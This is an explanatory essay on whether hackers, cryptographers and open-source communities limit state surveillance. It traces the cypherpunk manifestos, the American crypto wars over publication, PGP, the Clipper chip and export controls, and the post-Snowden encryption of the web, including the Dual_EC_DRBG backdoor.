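# Do decentralised technical communities limit how states misuse technology?

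## What the claim says and how to test it

Since the 1970s, programmers, academic cryptographers and hackers have fought governments over who may keep messages private, read them or block them. Many of them conclude from these disputes that people who make technology in the open, with nobody in charge, can keep states from using it for surveillance and control. If they are right, engineers provide some of the protection that a society would otherwise need from courts and parliaments.

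A technical community is a group of people who build, study or break technology and coordinate without a central authority. Examples include open-source developers, who publish code for anyone to use and change, and the volunteers who write internet standards. State misuse means a government using technology for surveillance or control in ways that break the law or violate basic rights.

### The claim in its early texts

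The most direct statements of the claim come from the cypherpunks, a group that Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, and Eric Hughes brought together in 1992 to discuss how encryption could defeat state surveillance. According to *Cypherpunk*, a glossary article in the journal Internet Policy Review, their mailing list had nearly a thousand members in the 1990s, from anarcho-capitalists to socialists. The members agreed more on method than on politics. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) wrote that nobody should expect governments or corporations to grant privacy out of kindness, so the cypherpunks would write the software themselves and give it away worldwide. He was confident this would work because he believed that nobody can destroy software or shut down a widely scattered system, and that a law against cryptography stops at the border of the country that passed it. He also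 wrote that privacy reaches only as far as the cooperation of one's fellows, which is in some tension with the rest of the manifesto.

In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, May (1988) predicted that untraceable networks would change governments' power to tax and regulate. He expected states to resist, citing national security and the technology's use by drug dealers and tax evaders. He granted that many of these concerns "will be valid" but expected the technology to spread anyway.

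John Gilmore, who co-founded the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told a conference in 1991 that he wanted privacy guaranteed "with physics and mathematics, not with laws". His better-known remark is that the net treats censorship as damage and routes around it. The earliest printed version found by the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2021), in *Quote*, is in a September 1993 book by the critic Howard Rheingold. Rheingold later recalled that Gilmore had denied being the source, but had no citation for the denial. Gilmore claimed the line as his own in *John Gilmore* (2007), an interview with Giganews, a company that sells access to Usenet.

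Gilmore had been talking about Usenet, a discussion system in which computers pass copies of messages to one another. If a site takes three feeds and one drops a message, the site still receives it from the other two, whether a censor or a full disk caused the gap. His claim accurately describes Usenet as long as the routes are separate. A site with one feed receives only what a censor on that feed lets through. Gilmore made a related point about web forums, where one person or company controls the forum and decides what people can say there.

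The most sweeping version came from another founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, John Perry Barlow (1996), in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*. Barlow was angry about an American telecommunications law which, as he read it, made swearing online a crime. He told governments that they had no sovereignty where internet users gather. He thought the "guard posts" that China, Germany, France and others were putting up might work for a short time but would fail once media carrying digital data covered the world. He accused the information industries of proposing laws that claim to own speech, and argued against them that people could copy any creation of the mind at no cost. He conceded that states would go on ruling people's bodies.

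### Encryption, metadata and AI models

Encrypting a message scrambles it so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In the older kind of encryption, both sides use the same key, so they must first find a safe way to share it. Public-key cryptography removes that difficulty by giving each person two related keys, one published and one kept secret. Anyone can scramble a message with the published key, but only the secret key will unscramble it, so people who have never met can write to each other privately. The owner can also sign a document with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the published one. These schemes rely on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but if the primes are large enough, no published method can recover them from the product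 on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

With end-to-end encryption, only the people communicating hold the keys, so the company that carries their messages cannot read them or give their content to the police. It may still be able to give the police metadata, meaning who wrote to whom, when and from where. An investigator who sees a call to a cancer clinic followed by a call to a solicitor who draws up wills can guess most of what is happening without hearing either call.

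An AI model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training. Some developers publish the file. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and alter such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, which the company can read, refuse or cut off. A handful of companies make the frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, and most of these companies keep the weights to themselves.

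### Why the claim might be true

The early texts rest on an argument in three steps. The first step, that rulers depend on other people's cooperation, is far older than computers. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, an essay of about 1552, Étienne de la Boétie asked how a tyrant with only two eyes could spy on a whole country. He answered that the tyrant's subjects lend him theirs, and that he would fall without a fight if they stopped serving him. Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, developed this idea into a theory with six sources of political power: authority, the number of people who obey, their skills and knowledge, habits of obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on people who can withhold their help. Sharp added that a ruler needs more help as control becomes more extensive and detailed. Mass surveillance is one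 of the most detailed forms of control, and it requires engineers to install the taps and mathematicians to break the codes.

The next step is that knowledge spreads and nobody can take it back. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann feared that a bill would force private communications to include backdoors, deliberate weaknesses that let a chosen party read protected data. He published his encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, for free so that too many people would have strong encryption for anyone to reverse its spread.

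Finally, protective tools are easier to copy than to defeat. An encryption key of *n* binary digits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra digit doubles the work of guessing the key but adds almost nothing to the user's work. A billion machines, each trying a trillion keys a second, would take about five billion years on average to guess a key of 128 binary digits. A state that faces such encryption will look for a way around it, perhaps through a flaw in the program, a seized phone or a company it can compel to help.

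Some of these steps are stronger than others. The arithmetic holds unless someone finds a mathematical shortcut, and published code is hard to withdraw. The dependence on cooperation is less certain, for reasons both of its theorists recognised. De la Boétie thought tyranny lasts because so many people profit from it. Five or six favourites have six hundred people under them, who have six thousand under them, until almost as many people gain from the tyrant as would prefer liberty. Sharp insisted that refusal must be widespread, survive punishment and come from groups able to act independently, since a ruler can deal with unorganised people one by one.

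Technical communities are small, and they rarely meet the first of Sharp's conditions. If ninety out of a hundred cryptographers turn down a commission, the state hires from the other ten. Refusal hurts the state only when a skill is so scarce that the state cannot find it elsewhere, and AI systems that can do the work could end that scarcity.

### Four ways to act

A community can act against a state by refusal, building, exposure or intrusion. Some invented examples:

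- Refusal: engineers at a telephone company decline to design the tap that a ministry has ordered.
- Building: volunteers release a free messaging program with end-to-end encryption.
- Exposure: a researcher finds government spyware on a reporter's phone and publishes the evidence.
- Intrusion: hackers break into a police server and copy the list of informers.

Building software can work without anyone's permission, provided enough people install it. Exposing misuse changes little until a court, a newspaper or a voter acts on the information. Breaking into computer systems is usually illegal, and it can hurt innocent people who appear in the files.

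### Objections in principle

In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu challenged Barlow on the point he had conceded. They argued that a state does not need to govern cyberspace if it can govern the people, companies and cables on its own territory. *Enforcing Law Online*, Orin Kerr's 2007 review of the book, retells their main example. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi goods. Yahoo said it could do so only by removing the auctions for everyone, and it did remove them after considering which of its assets France could seize. A data haven on Sealand, an abandoned tower in the North Sea, was meant to be beyond any government's reach, but it failed, partly because nobody would cooperate with companies based there. Providers that many users depend on are choke points, places where one actor can block,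 watch or switch off those users. Gilmore's three feeds do not help someone whose every route runs through one of these points. A later paper from the Hoover Institution adds that states now demand local storage of data and that companies often comply.

Goldsmith also doubted that tools for evading censorship could succeed. He told the interviewer Greg Ross that if Chinese users can find such a tool, the Chinese government can find it too.

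Kerr accepted much of this, then outlined a book that would argue the opposite, with nine examples of law failing online. One was the "Love Bug" virus of 2000, which did billions of dollars of damage and whose Filipino author escaped prosecution because the Philippines had no suitable law. Kerr proposed that a state's success depends on four things: whom it regulates (companies are easier to regulate than determined individuals), how much compliance it needs, who is ahead technically at the time, and how much money and political capital enforcement requires.

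The critics disagree about the second of these. Goldsmith and Wu held that controls "need not be perfect to be effective". Lauren Movius (2007), in another review, thought they dismissed the users who get round the controls and made a straw man of Barlow. Kerr expected Chinese censorship to fail in its purpose if millions evaded it. Both positions can be correct, depending on the government's aim. Controls that some people evade can still ensure that most people read approved news, but they cannot keep a single document secret.

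In *The Net Delusion*, Evgeny Morozov objects that the state uses the same technology. He told the broadcaster RFE/RL that authoritarian governments have benefited immensely from the web through propaganda, new kinds of censorship and increased surveillance. At an event on the book, the Carnegie Council described a regime that used technology to identify dissidents and later arrested them. *Times Higher Education*'s reviewer agreed that no good evidence shows the internet promoting democracy, but found the idea that it favours dictators scarcely more convincing. Morozov's argument is strongest against the hope that connection alone sets people free, and weaker against the cypherpunks, who feared the connected world for much the same reasons and therefore wanted encryption.

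The democratic objection is that nobody elected the hackers. Barlow admitted that his cyberspace had no elected government and was unlikely to get one, and Hughes did not much care whether other people approved of the software. The tools also shield criminals. May foresaw markets for extortion and assassination, and Kerr pointed out that sophisticated paedophiles can trade images behind proxy servers, which hide a user's location, with little fear of the police. When a parliament debates and passes an interception law, it has a mandate that a group of volunteers lacks. This objection assumes that communities do affect states, so it is not evidence that they don't. It also has much less force where nobody freely elected the government either.

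### Why "misuse" is itself in dispute

Some cases are easy to classify as misuse. Sarah Myers West (2018), in *Cryptographic imaginaries and the networked public*, recalls that a US Senate committee uncovered a thirty-year programme by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, to obtain copies of telegrams leaving the country. She also describes how the Ethiopian authorities charged the Zone 9 bloggers with, among other things, using encryption to protect their sources.

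Most of the arguments in democracies are harder. Police say that they must read suspects' messages to find violent extremists and that encryption leaves them "going dark". They believe a system can let officers in and keep foreign spies out. Privacy advocates reply that any such opening weakens the encryption for everyone. Officials also disagree with one another. Some former national security officials support strong encryption, but the FBI has not shared their view. The Clipper chip, an American proposal of the 1990s under which the government would have kept copies of users' keys, is one of these harder cases, because people disagreed over whether it was a means of lawful access or a tool for surveillance.

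Myers West, drawing on work by Gürses, Kundnani and van Hoboken, warns against treating encryption as an end in itself. Whom a state watches, and why, is a political question, and a purely technical answer leaves out race, gender and class. The number of encrypted messages is therefore a poor measure of misuse.

### A test for each case

A constraint is a lasting change in what a state can do, or in what it costs, that would not have happened without the community. To find out whether one exists, five questions need an answer in every case:

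1. What did the state want? Kerr's point about compliance applies here, since the same leak can ruin one aim and leave another intact.
2. What did the community do, and in which of the four ways?
3. What was the result after several years? Both sides adapt, so an early victory may not last.
4. Did the state reach its aim another way? If it lost access to messages, it may have turned to metadata or broken into phones.
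5. What other causes were at work? A company may have been protecting its sales, or a court may have been about to rule the same way.

Making misuse harder counts as a constraint even when the state keeps some access. An intelligence service that once read everyone's messages but must now break into phones one at a time has to choose its targets.

An episode in Kerr's review illustrates the questions, although it involved no misuse. The computer scientist Jon Postel had managed the internet's system of names and numbers since 1977 under a Defense Department contract, and American officials wanted the government to keep ultimate control. In 1998, for reasons that remain unclear, Postel asked the operators of eight of the twelve regional root servers, the machines at the top of that system, to treat his own server as the authoritative one, and all eight did. The White House official Ira Magaziner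 ended the matter by threatening to sue Postel and his employer unless he returned control. Nine years later, Kerr still described the government's control as unquestioned. The state got its way by threatening to sue one man and his employer, even though every operator he asked had cooperated with him.

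## American cryptographers against the NSA, 1975 to 2000

Between 1975 and 2000, American academics, programmers and software companies fought the federal government over who could study, publish and sell encryption. In January 2000 the government gave up most of its controls, and many technologists still cite the outcome as proof that a technical community can beat a state. *RIP George Davida, veteran of the original crypto wars* (Patti, 2026) is a typical account. It credits the cryptographer George Davida with protecting research, Martin Hellman of Stanford with protecting discussion, and Philip Zimmermann, who wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with protecting distribution.

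For much of this period, the cryptographers' opponent was the NSA, which reads foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), NSA officials feared that published research would lead foreign governments to adopt codes the agency could not break, or to notice weaknesses in the codes they already used. The research might also expose American codes, since some machines still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War. Few people regard spying on foreign governments as misuse. The researchers objected to the NSA's methods, which were to control what Americans could publish and, later, to hold the keys to their encrypted telephone calls.

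### The right to publish

In 1976 Hellman and a student, Whitfield Diffie, published "New Directions in Cryptography", the paper that introduced public-key cryptography. It includes a way for two strangers to agree on a secret number over a line anyone can tap. Suppose Alice and Bob openly agree on the numbers 11 and 2. Alice secretly picks 3, works out 2³ = 8 and sends 8. Bob secretly picks 4, works out 2⁴ = 16, divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 5. Alice raises Bob's 5 to the power 3 to get 125, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 4 to get 4,096. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so 4 is the shared secret. An eavesdropper who has seen 11, 2, 8 and 5 still has to work out which power of 2 Alice or Bob used. That is easy with numbers this small but impractical on an ordinary computer with numbers of six hundred digits.

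The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a working public-key system. After Scientific American described it in August 1977, 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. According to an internal NSA history quoted in the same article, the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, even though it accepted that they had worked without secret material. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had found much the same ideas a few years earlier, but GCHQ kept them secret until 1997. Somebody outside government would probably have found them eventually, but the American academics made them public.

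In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that publishing work such as Hellman's could break the law on arms exports. The institute had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University where Hellman's group would speak. Meyer's letter gave only a home address, but reporters from Science discovered that he worked for the NSA. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

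Hellman took the threat seriously. In a talk described in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, he recalled that the penalty could have been about five years in jail. Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, thought that publication was legal but warned him that if he lost in court, "we can't go to jail for you". Schwartz also advised against letting the students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, speak, because the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills. On 10 October 1977 the two students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their work, and the government took no action.

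In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that Davida had invented. Six months later the Patent Office sent a formal order warning that disclosing the device's principles to anyone except federal agents could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The order gave no reason, end date or route of appeal. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) attributes it to the NSA. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

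Inman next sought a law to restrict cryptographic research. According to the NSA history, the bill was "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration was protective of academic freedom. He had to settle for a voluntary scheme. A nine-member study group, which included the NSA's general counsel, proposed that authors send their papers to the agency when they sent them to a journal. Nobody had to take part or accept the agency's changes. Davida was the only member to dissent, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

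Wallerstein reported that by 1982 about 46 papers had gone through the NSA's prepublication review. The agency had raised security concerns about two of them, and in both cases it reached an agreement that satisfied everyone. The scheme ran for a decade until, as Inman recalled, it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied so fast. Judged by what it kept out of print, the NSA lost this dispute almost completely. Hardly any companies were lobbying for encryption at the time, but universities willing to defend their staff, a sympathetic press and doubts about whether censorship would survive a constitutional challenge were enough to defeat the agency.

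The agency did better with research money and technical standards. It already reviewed some grant applications to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of basic science. The NSA had let through the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA because, according to the agency's own history, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". When Adleman applied for a grant, the NSA offered to pay for the work itself. Adleman refused because he feared the agency would classify his results, and the NSF paid instead. But the NSF required him, in its award letter, to report any potentially classifiable results and withhold them for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them.

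The standards dispute concerned the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 and banks used widely. IBM had designed it with a 64-bit key. The NSA wanted 48 bits, and they compromised on 56. A 56-bit key is 256 times easier to guess than a 64-bit one. Diffie and Hellman campaigned publicly for a stronger standard but failed. In 1979 Inman called the allegation that the NSA had tampered with DES "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs, citing documents declassified since then, considers that statement misleading at best.

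### PGP and the Clipper chip

The academics had won the right to publish, but few people outside governments and banks encrypted anything. PGP let anyone with a personal computer encrypt messages. The program scrambles a message with a key that it uses only once, scrambles that key with the recipient's published key, then sends the scrambled message and the scrambled key. The 1991 release was posted only on American sites, but people abroad soon had copies.

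American law at the time put encryption software on the same list as weapons. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history that argues against new backdoors, reports that the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over possible export violations. It dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. Zimmermann had intended the copies to be impossible to recall, and a conviction would not have changed that.

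The government's main answer to the spread of encryption was the Clipper chip, which began as a response to a device AT&T announced in 1992 that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. Blaze learned of the plan from the New York Times. AT&T recalled the original device and brought out a version with the NSA's chip. In return, the government agreed to buy a large quantity at more than $1,000 each. Nobody else had to use Clipper, but officials hoped that government orders would make it the standard.

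Key escrow is the practice of keeping copies of users' keys, which officials could use only with legal authority. Every chip had a serial number and its own permanent key, the unit key. The government split each unit key into two halves, each useless alone, and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury.

At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a fresh 80-bit key for that call, the session key. They also exchanged a packet of 128 bits known as the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained:

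- the chip's serial number (32 bits)
- the session key, scrambled with the unit key (80 bits)
- a checksum (16 bits), a short number calculated from the call's details that lets the receiving chip detect a packet that someone has altered

The chip then scrambled the whole packet with a "family key" that all the chips shared. Police with a wiretap would record the packet and the call, and use the family key to read the serial number. They would send that number to the two agencies, which would each return half of the unit key. They could then use the unit key to unscramble the session key, and the session key to unscramble the conversation.

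To make sure that users sent the packet, the designers built each chip to decrypt nothing until it received a packet with a correct checksum. But the receiving chip did not have the sending chip's unit key, so it could test only the checksum, not whether the packet really contained the session key.

Blaze was able to exploit this because the NSA lent him samples of a plug-in computer card with a chip from the same family and agreed to let him publish the results. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) reports that the card rejected a packet with a single altered bit and packets from earlier sessions. However, a 16-bit checksum has only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so any random 128-bit string has a one in 65,536 chance of passing the test. A cheat could feed random strings to their own card until it accepted one, then send that string to the other party. The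 receiving chip would accept it and decrypt normally, but police who unscrambled the packet would find a meaningless serial number and key.

Each attempt took about 0.038 seconds and the search needed 65,536 attempts on average, so it took about 42 minutes. Because the strings are random, some searches would finish in minutes and about one in four would take longer than an hour. Sixty cards together would need less than 45 seconds on average. If both parties wanted to cheat, they could skip the search. The receiver's software could generate a valid packet and feed it to its own chip, so the sender never had to transmit one. Blaze credited Ken Shirriff with first noticing the checksum's weakness, in a Usenet post of January 1994.

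Blaze was open about the finding's limits. A 42-minute search was practical for stored files and e-mail but too slow for the telephone calls that Clipper was mainly meant to cover. The flaw could also be repaired. With a 32-bit checksum, the same search on one card would have taken about five years, although a longer checksum meant redesigning much of the system or leaving out part of the session key. NIST (1994) replied that the system had met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications that police could still tap lawfully. But Blaze had shown that the government's experts had failed to secure the one feature that justified the project, and the New York Times put the story at the top of its front page.

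Kehl and colleagues call the paper the "final death blow". Blaze was more modest, writing in 2011 that it may have hastened the end of key escrow, which would probably have failed anyway. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted spies. Clipper also required special hardware just as software encryption was becoming almost free.

The market record supports this view. Only AT&T ever produced a full product with the escrow system. Two of the 320 comments that NIST received on the plan were favourable, and 80 per cent of Americans opposed it in a CNN/Time poll of March 1994. The opponents included 26 of the largest computer companies and the cypherpunks, who planned a boycott of AT&T. Senator Patrick Leahy asked why any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys when so many others were on sale. His question was hard to answer because PGP was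 available for free. The community therefore contributed to Clipper's failure by supplying an alternative and expert criticism, while buyers and manufacturers contributed by not adopting it.

The government still got some of the access it wanted. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to keep their new digital networks open to wiretaps. Privacy groups won an important exception, under which a company does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them.

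### How the export controls ended

Officials kept pursuing key escrow after Clipper, this time through the export rules. Companies could generally export encryption only with keys of up to 40 bits. Some made a weak version for foreign customers and a strong one for Americans. Others could not afford two versions and sold the weak one to everybody, so the export limit also lowered security at home. From 1995 the government offered to let firms export stronger products if a certified third party held copies of the keys.

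In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow despite American lobbying, and the European Commission rejected it. In the same period almost a dozen experts, including Diffie, Rivest, Blaze and John Gilmore, concluded that an escrow system on the scale the police wanted would make everyone less secure, and that the field might not be able to build one.

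Several programmers set out to show that the export rules made no sense. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* with a floppy disk of the source code printed in it. Officials said he could export the book, but that the disk was subject to strict export controls. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

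Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle on paper and online, but government rules required him to get a licence first. In 1995 he sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, arguing that source code is speech and that the government may not make people ask permission before they speak. A federal judge accepted in 1996 that code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. Later that year the full appeals court decided to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling. The government changed its rules before the rehearing could take place, and *Bernstein v. United States* ended in 2003 without a binding precedent. The case mainly confronted the government with a serious risk of losing, although it is often remembered as the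 case that made code free speech.

The foundation also challenged the government's position on key lengths by building a machine to break DES, which used 56-bit keys. In July 1998 the machine, which cost less than $250,000, found the key to a test message in 56 hours. Testing around 90 billion keys a second, it had tried about a quarter of the 72 quadrillion possibilities. At that speed, it could have tried every possible 40-bit key, the length that companies could freely export, in about twelve seconds. Two months later the White House allowed companies to export products with 56-bit keys, which the foundation had just publicly shown it could break, without a licence or a plan for key recovery.

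By then the commercial argument had become very strong. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1998 estimate by the Economic Strategy Institute that the controls would cost American business between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. A university study of June 1999 found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and the products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. A majority of the House of Representatives, 258 members, sponsored a bill to end most of the controls.

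The controls came off in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | The White House moves commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, but keeps licences |
| September 1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products without a licence; banks, online finance and health records get further concessions |
| September 1999 | The White House announces that it will remove nearly all limits on retail products, whatever the key length |
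| January 2000 | The new rules take effect and also free published source code; limits remain for sanctioned countries and for foreign governments |

The order of these steps suggests that commerce was the main cause. The government eased export controls for banks and online sellers first. In August 1999 the president's advisory committee on encryption exports noted that the government had neglected private individuals. The Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies opposed the final change, which the New York Times reported as a surprise victory for Congress, high-technology companies and privacy groups. Acting alone, cryptographers and hackers had never persuaded the White House to overrule those agencies.

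Still, the industry's case relied on what the community had already done. Foreign firms could compete because the mathematics had been in print since the 1970s, when the NSA failed to keep it secret. Free programs such as PGP showed that the controls were not keeping strong encryption from foreigners. The exemption for published source code did little for companies selling closed products, but it gave people like Bernstein and Zimmermann what they had asked for. The most likely reason for the exemption is that the government risked losing in court. Without the academics and programmers, commercial pressure would probably have loosened the rules eventually, but on terms that suited banks and software firms, perhaps with some form of key escrow.

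### What the victory was worth

More than a quarter of a century later, Americans can still publish encryption software without the licence that Bernstein refused to seek. It is harder to say how much surveillance this change prevented. Blaze looked at the federal government's yearly count of legal wiretaps, then the latest, and found that police had met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and had obtained the evidence in all six. He argued that encryption stops bulk interception, but that an investigator with a particular target can usually find a readable copy or the key on some computer. These figures cover only criminal cases, not the NSA's foreign spying, and date from before most people had end-to-end encryption on their phones.

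The early damage to the NSA was smaller than the agency had feared. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign users adopted the new methods far more slowly than he had expected: "You had a supply but no demand for it." After 2000, the agency also secretly worked to weaken commercial encryption and the standards behind it.

The old export rules still caused harm after they ended. In March 2015 researchers found that an attacker could trick many Android and Apple devices into using the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, because programmers had never removed the option. By then those keys took only hours to break, so the attacker could steal passwords sent to a large number of websites.

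Meredith Whittaker, president of the organisation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, makes a more fundamental criticism. In *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s*, a keynote to the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, Whittaker (2024) accepts that 1999 was a win but argues that its legacy was to "trade privacy for encryption". In 1997 the Clinton administration published a framework for online commerce that endorsed advertising as a source of revenue and set no limits on surveillance by companies. Two years later it freed encryption. Companies quickly used encryption to secure payments, but the large e-mail providers never made PGP a standard feature. Companies collected more data about people than the state could have gathered itself, and the state could ask them for it. Whittaker says campaigners missed this because they saw government as the only threat and trusted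 the market.

Whittaker suggests that the security services may have given up control of encryption because they expected to get the data from companies, but she admits she has "no hard proof". Her example of the harm is the case of Jessica Burgess, a Nebraska mother who went to prison after Meta gave the police unencrypted Facebook messages about her daughter's abortion.

Bernstein, whose lawsuit Whittaker had praised, published a reply in October 2024, arguing that her speech gave no mechanism by which strong encryption could have produced corporate surveillance. Internet commerce was booming while the controls were still in force. Amazon's revenue rose from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, when some 95 per cent of encrypted web connections used a weak form of RSA. Credit agencies and marketing firms were compiling computer files on millions of people in the 1960s, and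 Facebook had half a billion users by 2010 without encrypting their connections. Long before the internet, the telegraph firms had also helped the state to spy by giving the NSA copies of telegrams. Bernstein added that the campaigners had not trusted business either. Hughes warned against corporations as well as governments in his 1993 manifesto, and Bernstein's lawyers told the court in 1995 that people needed protection from high-tech criminals too.

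Bernstein has the stronger argument about causes. If online shops and personal databases grew quickly with weak encryption, strong encryption cannot have made them possible. But he answers a stronger claim than the one Whittaker's speech mainly relies on, which is that the right to use encryption protects few people when companies decide whether to switch it on. His reply does not contradict that claim, and she does not propose that the government should have kept the controls. After January 2000, American export rules no longer prevented a company from encrypting its users' messages end to end, but no rule required it to, and in 2022 Meta could still read what Burgess and her daughter had written.

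## Encrypting the web after the Snowden disclosures

By 2013, American companies had been free to use strong encryption for thirteen years, yet most web pages were still sent unencrypted, so anyone along the route could read them. That June, Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked on the NSA's computer systems, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's secret documents. Engineers responded by encrypting most of the web within about seven years.

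### What the documents showed

On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order requiring the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA metadata on its customers' calls every day. Later documents described how the NSA also collected the content of communications. Under a programme called Prism, it sent American internet companies the e-mail addresses and other identifiers of foreigners it wanted to watch, and the companies had to hand over the messages. The agency also tapped cables, and in October the Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were copying traffic from the private links that Google and Yahoo each used to connect their own data centres.

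Encrypting those links stops someone who taps the cable from reading the data, but a state can still order the company at the end of the cable to hand it over, because the company can read it.

The telephone programme fits the definition of misuse because a federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised it. The cable taps are harder to classify because their official targets were foreigners.

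The documents also described a secret NSA programme against encryption, called Bullrun. *The NSA’s Secret Campaign to Crack, Undermine Internet Encryption* (Ball, Borger and colleagues, September 2013) reported that the NSA had spent billions of dollars on such work since 2000, after losing the public argument over the Clipper chip. The agency spent more than $250 million a year on a project to make commercial products "exploitable", often with the makers' help. It kept a database of keys for particular products, and independent cryptographers thought it had probably stolen many of them from companies' servers. It also broke into computers to copy messages before the owners encrypted them, and secretly added weaknesses to published standards.

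The office of the US Director of National Intelligence responded that trying to counter adversaries' encryption was part of the intelligence agencies' job. Snowden called properly built encryption "one of the few things that you can rely on", but warned that the NSA often bypassed it.

### A random number generator with a hidden key

One of the standards concerned random numbers. Encryption needs numbers that nobody can guess, so a computer gathers a little true randomness and uses a formula to stretch it into as many numbers as its programs need. The formula is public, but it works on a secret number, called the internal state, which changes with every step. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every number the formula will produce from then on.

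Dual_EC_DRBG was one of four generators in a standard that NIST published in 2006. Its two public constants, P and Q, are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying such a point by a number is easy, but working out the number afterwards is impractical. At each step the generator multiplies Q by the state to get its output, and P by the state to get the next state. There is some number *d* for which P = *d* × Q. Nobody can find *d* if the two points were picked independently, but a designer who makes one point from the other knows it.

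The powers and remainders of Diffie and Hellman's scheme have the same structure but are easier to follow. If every result is the remainder after division by 11, Q is 2, and the secret *d* is 3, then P is 2³ = 8.

1. The state is 6. The generator works out 2⁶ = 64 and outputs the remainder, 9.
2. It works out 8⁶ = 262,144, which leaves a remainder of 3. The new state is 3.
3. An eavesdropper sees the output, 9. Knowing *d*, they work out 9³ = 729, which also leaves 3, so they now have the state.
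4. They can predict the next output, 2³ = 8, and every later one.

Without *d*, the eavesdropper faces the same problem as someone listening to Alice and Bob.

The real generator also drops 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, Microsoft researchers Shumow and Ferguson substituted constants whose secret they knew and found that 32 bytes of output identified the generator's internal state every time.

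An eavesdropper can get that output because a web server sends some of its random numbers unencrypted when it opens a secure connection. The server uses other random numbers to make secret keys. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe tests on real software with substituted constants. A cluster of 16 processors needed less than three seconds to break a connection that used one product from the company RSA Security. Breaking a connection that used Microsoft's software took just over three hours in the harder of two cases.

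### Why the warning of 2007 changed little

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson presented their attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They said they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor, because they did not know how Q was chosen. They suggested discarding more bits of each output or generating a new random Q for each user. That November, Bruce Schneier publicised the problem in a Wired article, *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, and advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances.

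NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number, and kept the generator in the standard. When one reader of the blog post *Is there a backdoor in NIST’s SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007) called the matter appalling, another replied that this was unfair to the NSA and that a real backdoor was unlikely. Most cryptographers considered the matter closed because they assumed nobody would choose a generator thousands of times slower than its rivals.

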